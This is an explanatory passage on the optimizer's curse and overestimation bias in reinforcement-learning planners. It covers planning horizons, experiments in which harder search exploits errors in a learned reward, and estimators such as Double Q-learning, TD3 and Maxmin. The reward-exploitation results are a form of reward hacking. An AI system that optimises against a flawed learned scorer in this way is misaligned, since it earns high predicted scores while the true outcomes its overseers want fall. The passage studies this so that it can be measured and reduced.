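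In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had already given a statistical argument for planning less far ahead than the task requires. They judged policies with one discount factor but let the planner use a lower one. With a discount factor of 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors in the transition model cannot change its choice.

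Jiang and colleagues proved that, for a known reward function, the set of policies that are optimal under at least one transition model never loses members as the planning discount factor rises. When the discount factor is near 1, the set contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies, where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A low discount factor therefore limits how many policies a planner can choose because of errors in the transition model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) estimated the size of the set in random tasks and found that it grew gradually with the discount factor, which makes the discount factor a practical way to control it.

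Planning with a lower discount factor also has a cost, because the planner gives too little weight to later rewards. Jiang and colleagues derived an upper bound on the total loss that adds this cost to a term for model error,

(2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAΠ/p)/(2n))

where R is the largest reward, γ the planning discount factor, Π the number of policies that can come top, n the number of observations per state and action, and p the probability that the bound fails. As in the approximation √(2 ln N), the number of options enters through the square root of a logarithm, so it has only a modest effect. With ten states, two actions and p = 0.05, going from one policy to all 1,024 raises the square root by about 43%. Going from a discount factor of 0 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 10,000. In the bound, then, a short horizon helps mainly by limiting how far errors accumulate.

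The bound is too loose to use directly for setting the planning discount factor. With 20 observations per state and action, a true discount factor of 0.99 and a planning discount factor of 0.9, the bound is more than 170 times the largest reward, but no loss can exceed 100 times that reward.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each task they fitted models to 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random actions, with 1,000 data sets of each size. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between about 0.4 and 0.65, well below 0.99, and it rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* (2022) found the same relation for an agent that learns from a series of related tasks.

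Jiang and colleagues also compared the chosen policy's return in the fitted model with its return in the real task, using the true discount factor for both. As they raised the planning discount factor, which makes planning look further ahead, the return in the fitted model kept rising, but the real return rose and then fell. The disappointment is the difference between the two returns, so it grew once the real return began to fall.

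The best horizon depends on the data and the task. Jiang and colleagues had some success choosing it by cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and uses the rest to estimate the value of the resulting policy. They warn that these estimates can be biased too, because they come from a second estimated model and the inverse in the value formula makes them nonlinear in that model's errors.

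Recent planners with neural networks show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) kept a trained world model fixed and varied only how far ahead CEM planned. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard 6 steps on three tasks, but still higher on the fourth, Cartpole. Model error is probably not the only reason, because a longer sequence has more actions to optimize, and the same number of samples searches them less thoroughly.

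## What happens when planners search harder?

When a planner searches harder, the predicted return of its chosen plan rises, but the true return may rise, stay the same or collapse. The result depends on how well the model ranks the plans that the planner compares.

In the simplest form of the optimizer's curse, searching harder still raises the true return of the chosen plan. When the robot arm's true returns and the model's errors both had a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner among 1,000 plans had a predicted return about 23 points above the average plan's and a true return 11.5 points above it. With a million plans, these leads grow to 34.4 and 17.2 points, so the disappointment and the reward the robot collects both increase by almost 6 points. If harder search lowers the true return, the errors must be of a more damaging kind, such as errors that grow as the search moves away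 from the training data.

### What a clean test needs

A test of search strength has to vary the search while keeping the model fixed, for example by adding candidates or lowering MPPI's temperature. The experimenters also have to execute the plans and record the true returns, because predicted returns rise with harder search whether or not the plans get better.

If true return falls when a planner searches harder, the optimizer's curse may not be the cause. A planner that looks 20 steps ahead may pick a plan that is excellent for 20 steps and disastrous afterwards, even if all its predictions are correct. A test for the curse therefore needs a control in which the same planner searches equally hard with correct predictions.

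Bakshi and Bose (2026) ran such a test in *Goodhart in the Planner*, using simulated robots that plan with a reward learned from preferences. A labeller picks the better of two clips of a robot, and a neural network, the scorer, learns to give each step a reward so that preferred clips get higher totals. If the totals for two clips are A and B, the training method assumes that the labeller prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(B − A)). Such labels fix the scores only up to scale and offset, so the difference between predicted and true return has no direct meaning here. The test instead shows what happens to the true return.

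The planner, MPPI, generated 256 plans of 20 actions at each step by adding noise to the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The temperature ranged from 3, for a gentle search, to 0.01, for a hard one. In the main runs, the planner predicted motion with the simulator's true physics, so all errors in its scores came from the learned reward.

Two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, reward a simulated body for running or hopping forward. Crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs of clips for each, and their choices matched the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. In three tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program labelled these clips with deliberate noise and was right on 86% to 88% of pairs. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some of the drawer and plate clips themselves,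 without knowing the true returns.

### Results with a learned reward

The table gives average true returns over 10 or 20 runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planner | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
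| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

On HalfCheetah, searching harder with the learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262, well below the cloned policy's return without planning. With the true reward, the same change in search raised the return from 884 to 980, so errors in the learned reward caused the fall.

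In Hopper, harder search lowered the return with the learned reward, but it also lowered the return in the control runs with the true reward, from 575 to 396. In most of these runs the hopper fell over before the end of the episode, a danger that a 20-step plan can miss. At the hardest setting, the return was 40 points lower with the learned reward than with the true reward, with standard errors of 39 and 26 points. That difference is too small to attribute the drop to the learned reward.

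Increasing the number of synthetic labels from 500 to 2,000 helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948 but lowered it on the plate task from 977 to 319.

### How a scorer with 97% accuracy failed

The scorer trained on the most accurate labels produced the worst result. One of the two researchers had made these labels by comparing 300 pairs of drawer clips, and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they reached a decision on. The scorer predicted held-out labels with 97% accuracy, the highest of any scorer in the study. The arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search but in none of the 20 with hard search. In a recorded episode, the gripper pulled in front of the handle without touching it.

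The problem seems to come from the 55 pairs of clips that the labeller could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Removing 55 random pairs gave the same result. But when they removed the 55 undecided pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened the drawer. The planner needed information about which of two similar clips was better, and the labels did not contain it.

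Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because it measures a different skill. The labelled arm clips included runs with anything from no added noise to a great deal, so many of the comparisons were probably easy, whereas the planner has to rank 256 variations on one plan. Bakshi and Bose measured the correlation between learned and true returns across those variations. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a correlation of only 0.07. The Hopper scorer's single-step rewards had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true rewards on its labelled data, but its returns for the planner's candidates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true returns.

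### The point where more search starts to hurt

A short calculation shows why this correlation matters. MPPI gives plan i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(ηVᵢ), where Vᵢ is the predicted return and η is 1 divided by the temperature. When η increases slightly, the weight changes at the rate wᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄), where V̄ is the weighted average of the predicted returns. If μᵢ is the true return of plan i, the weighted average of the true returns changes at the rate

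Σ wᵢ μᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)

This is the covariance between predicted and true returns under the current weights. Harder search therefore improves the average true return of the weighted plans as long as the two are positively correlated among the plans that carry the weight. A gentle search spreads the weight over all 256 plans, while a hard search concentrates it on the few with the highest predicted returns. A scorer that can separate good plans from bad ones may still rank those few in the wrong order.

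On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the true return rose and then fell as the weights became more concentrated. It peaked when the weights were about as concentrated as an equal split among the best 61 of the 256 plans on HalfCheetah and the best 94 on Hopper. With 500 labels, the returns on the drawer and plate tasks fell from the start.

Bakshi and Bose also compared the true 20-step return of the weighted plans with that of the average candidate at each step, and added up the differences over a drawer episode. The total was +632 with the true reward, −151 with 500 synthetic labels, and −373 with human labels. With either set of labels, the planner would on average have found better plans by ignoring the scores. On the plate task, the arm earned less but the total stayed positive, because the loss arose beyond the 20 steps that each search considers.

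The scorer's estimate of the executed episode helps separate two kinds of failure. On the drawer with synthetic labels, this estimate rose while the true return fell. In a recorded episode, the hand moved into a part of the workspace that the training data never covered, so the search had apparently found states that the scorer overrates. On the plate task, and on the drawer with human labels, both the estimate and the true return fell. Each plan looked good when the planner chose it, but the predicted reward did not appear once the planner had replanned. Bakshi and Bose identify this second pattern with the optimizer's curse, though they offer both explanations as interpretations, not proven mechanisms.

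### Learned dynamics and best-of-N

In the main runs, the planner used a simulator to predict motion. Bakshi and Bose also tested two tasks with a learned model in its place, an ensemble of five networks fitted to logged data. With the learned reward, harder search still reduced the true return, from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task.

With the true reward and learned dynamics, hard search earned 688 and 1,013, less than the 980 and 1,090 it earned with perfect physics but more than the cloned policy's 412 and 898. Errors in the predicted motion reduced the benefit of search without making it harmful, so the learned reward caused most of the harm in these experiments. Hard search similarly exploited a scorer that worked from camera images. It opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs, even though the scorer's held-out accuracy was 0.87.

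The problem also affects a much simpler method called best-of-N, in which a robot generates N possible next actions and executes the one that a learned verifier rates highest. In this experiment, the N actions were noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. With N = 1, where there is no selection, the arm earned a return of 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With N = 16 and a verifier trained on 500 synthetic pairs, it earned 530 and 375. On the plate task, even N = 4 did worse than N = 1. With 2,000 training pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N. A perfect verifier also did so and recovered the full return of the original action.

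These experiments used small networks and simulated robots, and only two people provided the human labels. Still, the drops on HalfCheetah and the drawer and plate tasks are large compared with the variation between runs, and the control rules out the search method itself as the cause.

### Did the planner miss the solution or reject it?

When a planner fails, either the model scored the plans inaccurately or the search never tried a good one. Harder search can help in the second case. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) devised a test to distinguish the two cases and applied it to planners that use learned world models to predict camera images in compressed form. These planners use CEM to minimize a cost, which is mainly the distance between the predicted final image and an image of the goal. A low cost corresponds to a high predicted return.

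For most tasks, Jia and colleagues took a short piece of a recorded demonstration, replayed its actions and used the last frame as the goal, so the demonstrated actions were a known solution. After each failure, they calculated the model's cost for that solution. If it was lower than the cost of every recorded candidate, they called this a search failure, because the planner would have chosen the solution if CEM had tried it. If any candidate's cost was equal or lower, they called it a scoring failure.

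In PushT, the task is to push a T-shaped block into a given position with a disc. CEM scored 9,000 plans per task, yet 17 of its 20 failures on the development tasks were search failures. On the official test episodes, search failures made up 29 of 34 failures with the world model DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with another, JEPA-WM. Jia and colleagues also executed 900 of CEM's candidates for each development task. Even a perfect choice among them would have turned only 3 of the 20 failures into successes.

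The result was the opposite on Meta-World, where DINO-WM failed on 67 of 112 tasks and JEPA-WM on 85, and none of these were search failures. The cost formula worked well when Jia and colleagues applied it to the real final images, separating successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. On the predicted images, the AUROC was 0.54. The known solutions had a real cost of zero but a typical predicted cost of 0.58, while CEM's choices had a predicted cost of 0.32.

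CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed on 68 of the Meta-World tasks. In all 68, its real cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. This comparison doesn't directly measure the optimizer's curse because it covers only failures. Failed plans tend to have high real costs, so looking only at them would make the predictions seem too optimistic even if they were right on average over all tasks.

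In a further experiment, Jia and colleagues stored the PushT models' numbers at lower precision, which made the predictions worse, and kept the tasks and the planner the same. With DINO-WM, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. JEPA-WM had no scoring failures at 6 bits, but they made up 73% of its failures at 4 bits and all of them at 3 bits. At least on this task, the quality of the predictions therefore determines which kind of failure dominates.

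### Four times as many candidates

If this diagnosis is right, a larger search should help on PushT and do little on Meta-World. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many candidates and counted the tasks it solved.

| Environment and model | Standard search | Four times larger | Rank correlation of cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.51 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 | 0.24 |
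| Meta-World, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 | −0.10 |
| Meta-World, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 | −0.02 |

The last column gives the correlation across tasks between the fall in predicted cost and the fall in real cost. Before measuring any real costs of the larger search, Jia and colleagues predicted that this correlation would be above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Meta-World, and all four predictions were right. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with each model, but the real outcomes did not improve correspondingly.

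The evidence is clearer for DINO-WM than for JEPA-WM, where the difference between the two environments could be due to chance. With the larger search, JEPA-WM solved seven more Meta-World tasks, more than the predicted limit of three, but this gain could also be due to chance. No result in the table resembles the collapse on the drawer. On Meta-World, the larger search mostly found plans with higher predicted returns that did not perform better.

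A larger CEM run changes where candidates are sampled as well as how many there are. To change only the number, Jia and colleagues let the model choose from random subsets of plans that they had already executed. For each of 168 new Meta-World tasks, they had 30 pieces of demonstrations, and at least one of the 30 worked on 95% of the tasks. Choosing by real cost solved 80% of the tasks. Choosing by predicted cost solved 50% with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, only a few percentage points more than the 45% solved by picking at random.

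### An error model for the choice

Jia and colleagues explain both patterns with a simple model in which a plan's predicted cost is its real cost plus an error. They assume a fixed list of N candidates and errors that average zero, are unrelated to the real costs, and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let a be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and b the plan with the lowest real cost. The planner preferred a, so

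real cost of a − real cost of b ≤ error of b − error of a

The left-hand side is the regret. The real costs alone determine which plan is b, so b's error averages zero. The error of a is at worst the most negative of the N errors, and the size of that most negative error averages at most σ√(2 ln N). The average regret is therefore at most σ√(2 ln N). Jia and colleagues state a bound twice as large, which is correct but looser than their assumptions require.

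If σ is small compared with the differences between good and bad plans, the planner will nearly always pick a good plan when it has one, so its failures mean that it had none. If σ is large, a plan may have the lowest predicted cost mainly because of its error. The bound also suggests why quadrupling the search changed so little. Going from 9,000 to 36,000 candidates on PushT raises √(2 ln N) by only 7%. Lowering MPPI's temperature from 3 to 0.01 is a much stronger intervention because it moves the planner from a broad average almost to a single candidate.

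The bound assumes a fixed list of plans, which CEM does not use, so it is only a guide to CEM's behaviour. The model also can't explain the worst results on the drawer. If errors are independent and follow the same distribution, a better plan is at least as likely to win as a worse one, so choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. The negative totals on the drawer suggest that errors are larger for some plans or are related to the plans' true returns.

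### When harder search does no harm

Harder search helped on one of Bakshi and Bose's arm tasks, opening a window. The arm's return was 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, whatever the number of labels. The candidates in these experiments are noisy copies of the cloned policy's plan, and most are worse than the original, so selection must make up for that loss before search can bring any benefit. On the window task, the noise lowered the true plan return by only 0.33 standard deviations, and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. In the other settings, the noise lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2, and selection recovered only part of the loss. Much of the window task took place in states outside the labelled data, so unfamiliar states alone do not make search harmful.

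Predicted returns can also stay close to actual returns when a planner searches only lightly. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) describe a planner that takes five candidate plans from a trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step and picks the best. On Acrobot Swingup, where a two-link pendulum has to swing upright, the difference between predicted and actual returns was small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short planning horizon and constant replanning kept it small.

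The small number of candidates is another likely reason. If errors are independent and normal, the highest-rated of five equally good plans is overrated by 1.16 standard deviations on average, compared with 3.24 for the highest-rated of 1,000. All five also start near the same policy, so they probably share much of their error. The Acrobot result is good evidence that a planner can avoid a large gap, but it is weak evidence about what a harder search with the same model would do. In a separate test, Spieler and Behnke found that more gradient steps or a longer horizon could lower returns in some environments, possibly because of model errors.

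A large gap between predicted and actual return doesn't have to come from search either. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compares several planners on a simulated robot that has to reach goals without touching hazards. One planner repeatedly improved a single plan by solving a simplified problem around it, while versions of MPPI and CEM drew up to 65,536 action sequences per round at the shortest horizon. When planning ten steps ahead, every planner overestimated its return by about the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19. These errors are large, since MPPI and CEM earned only about 1 per episode on the easier of the two tasks. At horizons of 20 and 30 steps, the overestimates grew to at most 2.56 and were still similar across planners.

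Younger attributes this optimism to the value function, which estimates the rewards beyond the planning horizon. Its training gives underestimates a weight of 0.7 and overestimates 0.3, so that it approximates the value of the better actions in the data. This would raise the predictions for all plans, including those the planner rejects. The explanation is plausible, because if selection had caused most of the gap, planners that search so differently would probably not have almost the same gap. But Younger did not test it separately, for example by measuring the error on randomly chosen plans.

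The measurement also leaves out some of the plans that probably had the worst forecasts. Younger compared predicted and actual returns only when at least 299 steps remained in the episode, so that nearly all of the discounted return would be visible. An episode ends when the robot touches a hazard, and about two thirds of these accidents happened in the first 300 steps. Most episodes with an accident therefore contributed little or nothing to the average.

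In this study, with 128 times as many sampled sequences, MPPI's return on the easier task rose from 0.87 to 1.15, while CEM's hardly changed, from 0.98 to 0.94. However, the share of CEM's episodes with accidents rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners' returns rose and their accident rates stayed about the same.

### How to report a predicted-versus-real gap

The gap between predicted and true return is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the planner searched. Suppose the robot arm's model overestimates every plan by 4 points, and the true returns and the remaining errors are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, as before. The expected gap is then about 9 points with ten candidates and 15 points with 1,000. An engineer comparing two systems by these gaps alone might conclude that the one with the smaller gap has a better model, even though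 the models are identical.

A report should therefore state the number of candidates per search. For CEM, it should also give the number of rounds and how many plans are kept in each; for MPPI, the temperature; and for a gradient planner, the number of starting points and steps. It should also include the planning horizon and the source of the candidates, since noisy copies of a good policy are very different from random motor commands.

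The report also needs the model's error on a fixed set of plans that nobody selected by score. The robot's engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Before any scoring, draw 100 plans at random from the distribution that the planner samples first, and keep this set for all later comparisons.
2. Record the predicted return of each plan, execute it to the end without replanning, and average the difference between predicted and true return.
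3. Run the planner from the same starting positions at several search strengths, execute each chosen plan to the end, and average the difference again.
4. Subtract the first average from the second to get the part of the gap that comes from selection.

In the example, the average error on the fixed set would be about 4 points, and subtracting it would leave about 5 points for ten candidates and 11 for 1,000. With an error spread of 5 points, 100 plans are enough to estimate the average error to within about half a point, not counting the randomness of individual runs.

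Engineers should include every trial in the averages. Leaving out the successes would exaggerate the gap, and leaving out runs that ended early could hide the largest gaps. At each search strength, they should also report the true returns of the chosen plans next to the gap. If a simulator is available, they should include the true returns of a control planner with perfect scores. If the gap widens while the true return still rises, they should correct the forecast and can keep searching. If the true return falls and the control's does not, they should search less or improve the model.

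## Can a second estimate remove the bias?

A second, independent estimate of the chosen plan's return removes the expected disappointment. It is right on average because it does not contain the errors that led to the plan being chosen. But splitting the data to get this estimate makes the choice slightly worse, and the second estimate is, on average, lower than the best plan's return. Two learned models are also rarely independent, so in practice some of the bias remains.

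### Choosing with one half, valuing with the other

In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt called this method the double estimator. It has three steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Estimate every plan's return from half A, and choose the plan with the highest estimate.
3. Estimate the chosen plan's return from half B, and use that number as the forecast.

In the earlier roulette example, the best of 38 bets after 1,000 spins each typically showed a gain of about 34 cents. If the planner uses 500 spins to pick the best bet and the other 500 to estimate its return, the second estimate will usually be far from 34 cents, and over many repetitions it will average the true loss of 5.3 cents.

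The proof requires the estimates from half B to be unbiased and independent of those from half A.

1. Half A alone determines the choice, so knowing which plan won gives no information about the errors in half B.
2. Whichever plan wins, its estimate from half B therefore averages its true return, and the expected disappointment is zero.
3. No plan has a higher true return than the best one, so the double estimate averages at most the best plan's true return.

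The double estimate averages less than the best true return exactly when half A has some chance of picking an inferior plan. If all the plans are equally good, it has no bias, although the maximum estimator does worst in this case. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the estimates from half A, so the forecast for the chosen plan is unbiased even if those estimates are biased or share errors with one another.

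### Two plans with returns of 1 and 0

Suppose two plans have true returns of 1 and 0, and each half of the data gives an independent estimate of each plan's return, with a normal error of standard deviation 1. In half A, the difference between the two estimates averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.41, so the better plan has the higher estimate and is chosen 76% of the time. The chosen plan is therefore worth 0.76 on average, and the double estimate also averages 0.76.

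A planner that uses all the data at once has smaller errors, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each plan. It picks the better plan 84% of the time, so its choice is worth 0.84 on average. Its winning estimate averages 1.08, which is 0.24 more than the chosen plan's average worth but only 0.08 more than the better plan's worth.

Double estimation gives an unbiased forecast of the return of the plan it selects, but that plan is slightly worse. Double estimation also underestimates the best plan's return by 0.24, an error three times as large as the maximum estimate's. The result depends on how much the plans' returns differ.

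| Difference in true return | Maximum minus best true return | Double estimate minus best true return | Maximum minus true return of the plan it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | +0.01 | −0.16 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

For differences above about half a point, the maximum is closer on average to the best plan's return than the double estimate is, and it varies less. With a difference of 1, its root-mean-square error about the best return is 0.65, compared with 1.11 for the double estimate. Swapping the roles of the halves and averaging the two results reduces the double estimate's error to 0.93.

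An engineer can also choose with all the data and use the double estimate only as a forecast. In this example the forecast would be 0.08 too low, because it estimates the value of a plan chosen with half the data, while the plan chosen with all the data is worth 0.84.

### Why no estimator is right in every case

Both columns of errors about the best return contain nonzero values, and no other method could remove the bias in every case. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt cites a 1968 proof by Blumenthal and Cohen that no estimator of the larger of two normal means is unbiased for all possible means. Dhariyal, Sharma and Krishnamoorthy extended the result in 1985 to any number of options and to many other distributions.

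Suppose one plan has a true return of 0 and the other has a true return of x. The larger true return is 0 when x is negative and x when x is positive, so its graph has a corner at zero. With normal errors, the average of any estimator changes smoothly with x. A smooth curve cannot match a corner exactly, so no estimator of the larger true return is unbiased for every x.

An estimator can still be unbiased for particular values, as the double estimate is when the plans are equal. Averaging the maximum and the double estimate would nearly cancel their errors when the plans differ by 0.5, but the average would be 0.20 too high when the plans are equal and 0.08 too low when they differ by 1. To pick the right weights, an engineer would need to know how far apart the plans are, which is part of what the engineer is using the data to find out.

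### Cross-validation

Cross-validation extends the double estimator to more than two parts. The standard version divides the data into, say, ten parts, uses nine to choose an option and the tenth to estimate its value. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the ten estimates. Van Hasselt proved that, if the individual estimates are unbiased, the result on average never exceeds the true value of the best option, and falls below it whenever an inferior option has some chance of being chosen.

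He also proposed the reverse, which chooses using one part of the data and estimates the value of that choice using the other nine. This makes the choice worse but the estimate less variable. In the example with returns of 1 and 0, standard ten-part cross-validation averages 0.83 and the reversed version averages 0.62.

Which version is more accurate depends heavily on the problem. Van Hasselt simulated advertisements with click rates spread evenly between 2% and 5%, dividing 300,000 visitors equally among them. With 30 advertisements, the maximum was the most accurate estimator of the best click rate, and the most extreme reversed version, which chooses using a single visitor per advertisement, was by far the least accurate. With 3,000 advertisements, the maximum was the least accurate and that reversed version was almost the best, because its error stayed at about 1.3 percentage points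 while the other estimators' errors grew.

In another test, he fitted polynomials of different degrees to 81 noisy points and estimated how well the best degree would predict new points. The maximum had a bias of 0.018, and cross-validation that left out one point at a time had a bias of −0.190. The maximum was more accurate than every version of cross-validation here, partly because holding back data made the fitted polynomials worse.

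In the same paper, van Hasselt discusses a 2006 experiment in which Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. Taking the lowest error among the settings they tried gave an estimate of 41.7%, which is too optimistic. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning inside each part of the data, gave 54.2%, which is too pessimistic. Varma and Simon blamed the excess on leaving one case out of each training set, but van Hasselt attributes it to the bias from choosing inferior settings.

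Varma and Simon's explanation is probably the better one. With two equally common classes, guessing gives an error rate of 50%. If even the best setting did no better than guessing, the others probably didn't either, and by van Hasselt's own theorem cross-validation has no selection bias when all options are equally good. But removing one case from a balanced data set leaves the other class in the majority, which can make a classifier more likely to get the removed case wrong.

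Van Hasselt advises computing both the maximum and a cross-validated estimate, which are more likely to be accurate if they are close to each other. If they are far apart, averaging them is not a safe compromise, for the reason given above.

### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

Q-learning takes a maximum over noisy values at every update, so a second estimate has to enter at every update too. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two tables of action values, Q_A and Q_B. After each step in the environment, the agent picks one of the tables at random to update. If it picks Q_A, the target is

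target = r + γ × Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

and if it picks Q_B, the two tables swap roles. Each experience therefore trains only one table. To decide how to act, the agent can use the average of both.

In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them. On the grid of nine squares, it earned much more reward per step, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting square's value was not much closer to the correct 0.36 than Q-learning's. It therefore found a better policy without accurate values. Van Hasselt also proved that Double Q-learning converges to the correct values under conditions similar to those for Q-learning.

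The tables are not fully independent, even though they are updated using different experiences. Each target for Q_A contains a value from Q_B, and vice versa, so errors in one table affect the other. The proof for two separate halves of a data set applies to a single target with independent values, not to the whole course of learning.

Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues tested on Atari games, gets a second estimate without adding a network. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, the target network, to stop its targets from changing at every update. Double DQN selects the action with the current network and values it with this older copy. Van Hasselt and colleagues acknowledged that this does not fully separate selection from valuation. The older copy was the current network a few thousand updates earlier, so both may overrate the same action.

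### Taking the lower of several estimates

TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger published in 2018, addresses overestimation in tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's motors. One network, the actor, proposes an action, and two others, the critics, estimate its value. TD3 trains both critics towards a single target based on the lower of their two values. This technique, called clipped double Q-learning, became standard in later methods such as Soft Actor-Critic.

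Despite its name, clipped double Q-learning differs from the double estimator. As Nagarajan and colleagues point out, both critics learn from the same data, towards the same target, and evaluate the same proposed action. Using the lower value counteracts overestimation by adding a downward bias. If two unbiased critics have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the lower of their values for a fixed action is 0.56 too low on average.

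Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the strength of this correction adjustable. Maxmin Q-learning keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the lowest of them for each action, and then takes the highest of these lowest values across the actions. For M equally good actions and independent errors spread uniformly between −τ and τ, the average bias of a target is

γτ(1 − 2t), where t = 1/(1 + 1/N) × 2/(2 + 1/N) × … × M/(M + 1/N)

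With one estimate, this reduces to Thrun and Schwartz's formula for Q-learning. For ten actions and errors of up to 1, the bias before discounting is as follows.

| Number of estimates | Bias with ten equally good actions | Bias if one action is far better than the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.46 | −0.33 |
| 3 | +0.19 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.004 | −0.60 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −0.78 |

When ten actions are equally good, using the lowest of four estimates removes almost all of the bias. With only two equally good actions, even the lowest of two estimates is slightly too low on average. In the last column, the best action is always chosen, so only its own errors matter and the bias is the average of the lowest of N uniform errors, −τ(N − 1)/(N + 1). No single N therefore removes the bias in every state, and an agent that always uses four estimates will value some states almost correctly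 and underrate others by 0.60.

Lan and colleagues showed that the direction of the bias can determine what an agent learns. In their test, an agent could end the episode for a reward of 0 or move to a state with eight actions, whose rewards were very noisy but had the same average. When that average was −0.1, Double Q-learning was the fastest to learn to avoid the noisy state. Q-learning was the fastest to learn to enter it when the average was +0.1, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

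Lan and colleagues attribute this failure to underestimation. The proof for independent halves implies no underestimation here, since the eight actions are equally good. It probably arises because the agent gathers its own data. An action that starts with a few bad rewards looks poor in both tables, so the agent seldom tries it again and its estimated value stays too low. An action that starts well gets more trials, which bring its estimated value down.

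### Fair forecasts of a bad policy

Underestimation can also trap an agent that tries every action equally often. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the starting state, staying pays 1.1 per step and leaving pays 1. Leaving leads to a second state that pays 1 per step forever, whatever the agent does. Under the best policy, which is always to stay, the starting state is worth 110 and the second state is worth 100.

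Now suppose that every update adds new errors, uniform between −1 and 1, to the action values, and that the starting state currently has a value of 100.16. Before the errors, staying is worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, and leaving is worth 100. The difference of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the agent ranks staying first only 62% of the time. The double estimate is fair for this mixture of choices, so the new value averages

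0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100 = 100.16

which is where it started. On average, then, the updates leave the value unchanged, even though it is almost 10 points below the correct one. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Ren and colleagues found two others, at 101.16 and at the correct 110. Below 101.16, the average update moves the value back towards 100.16, and above it, towards 110.

They also proved that, in their model, every fixed point of Double Q-learning is the true value of some policy. The value of 100.16 is an accurate forecast for an agent that leaves 38% of the time. The example with two plans gave the same result, but here the forecast affects the next choice, so accurately valuing poor choices leads the agent to keep making them.

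A series of favourable errors can push the value past 101.16, after which the agent usually finds the best policy, but this may take a long time. In a simulation with normal errors, the agent had not found it after 200,000 iterations in nearly a third of the runs. Clipped double Q-learning can also get stuck in a slightly modified version of the task.

Q-learning does no better in the example, so this is not an argument for returning to it. Under the same error model, its values settle at about 133 for both states, because the second state has two equally good actions and the maximum of their estimates is too high at every update. Q-learning then ranks staying first only about 60% of the time, and it has no fixed point at the correct values to reach. All of this, like the worst case for Q-learning, assumes errors that never average out.

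As a remedy, Ren and colleagues stop the target from falling below a second value, which they calculate by dynamic programming from a coarse table of past experience. In the example, a lower limit of 100.5 was enough to free the agent. On several Atari games, the method learned faster and reached higher scores than Double DQN. But it can reintroduce overestimation if the coarse table's values are too high.

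### Deep Double Q-learning

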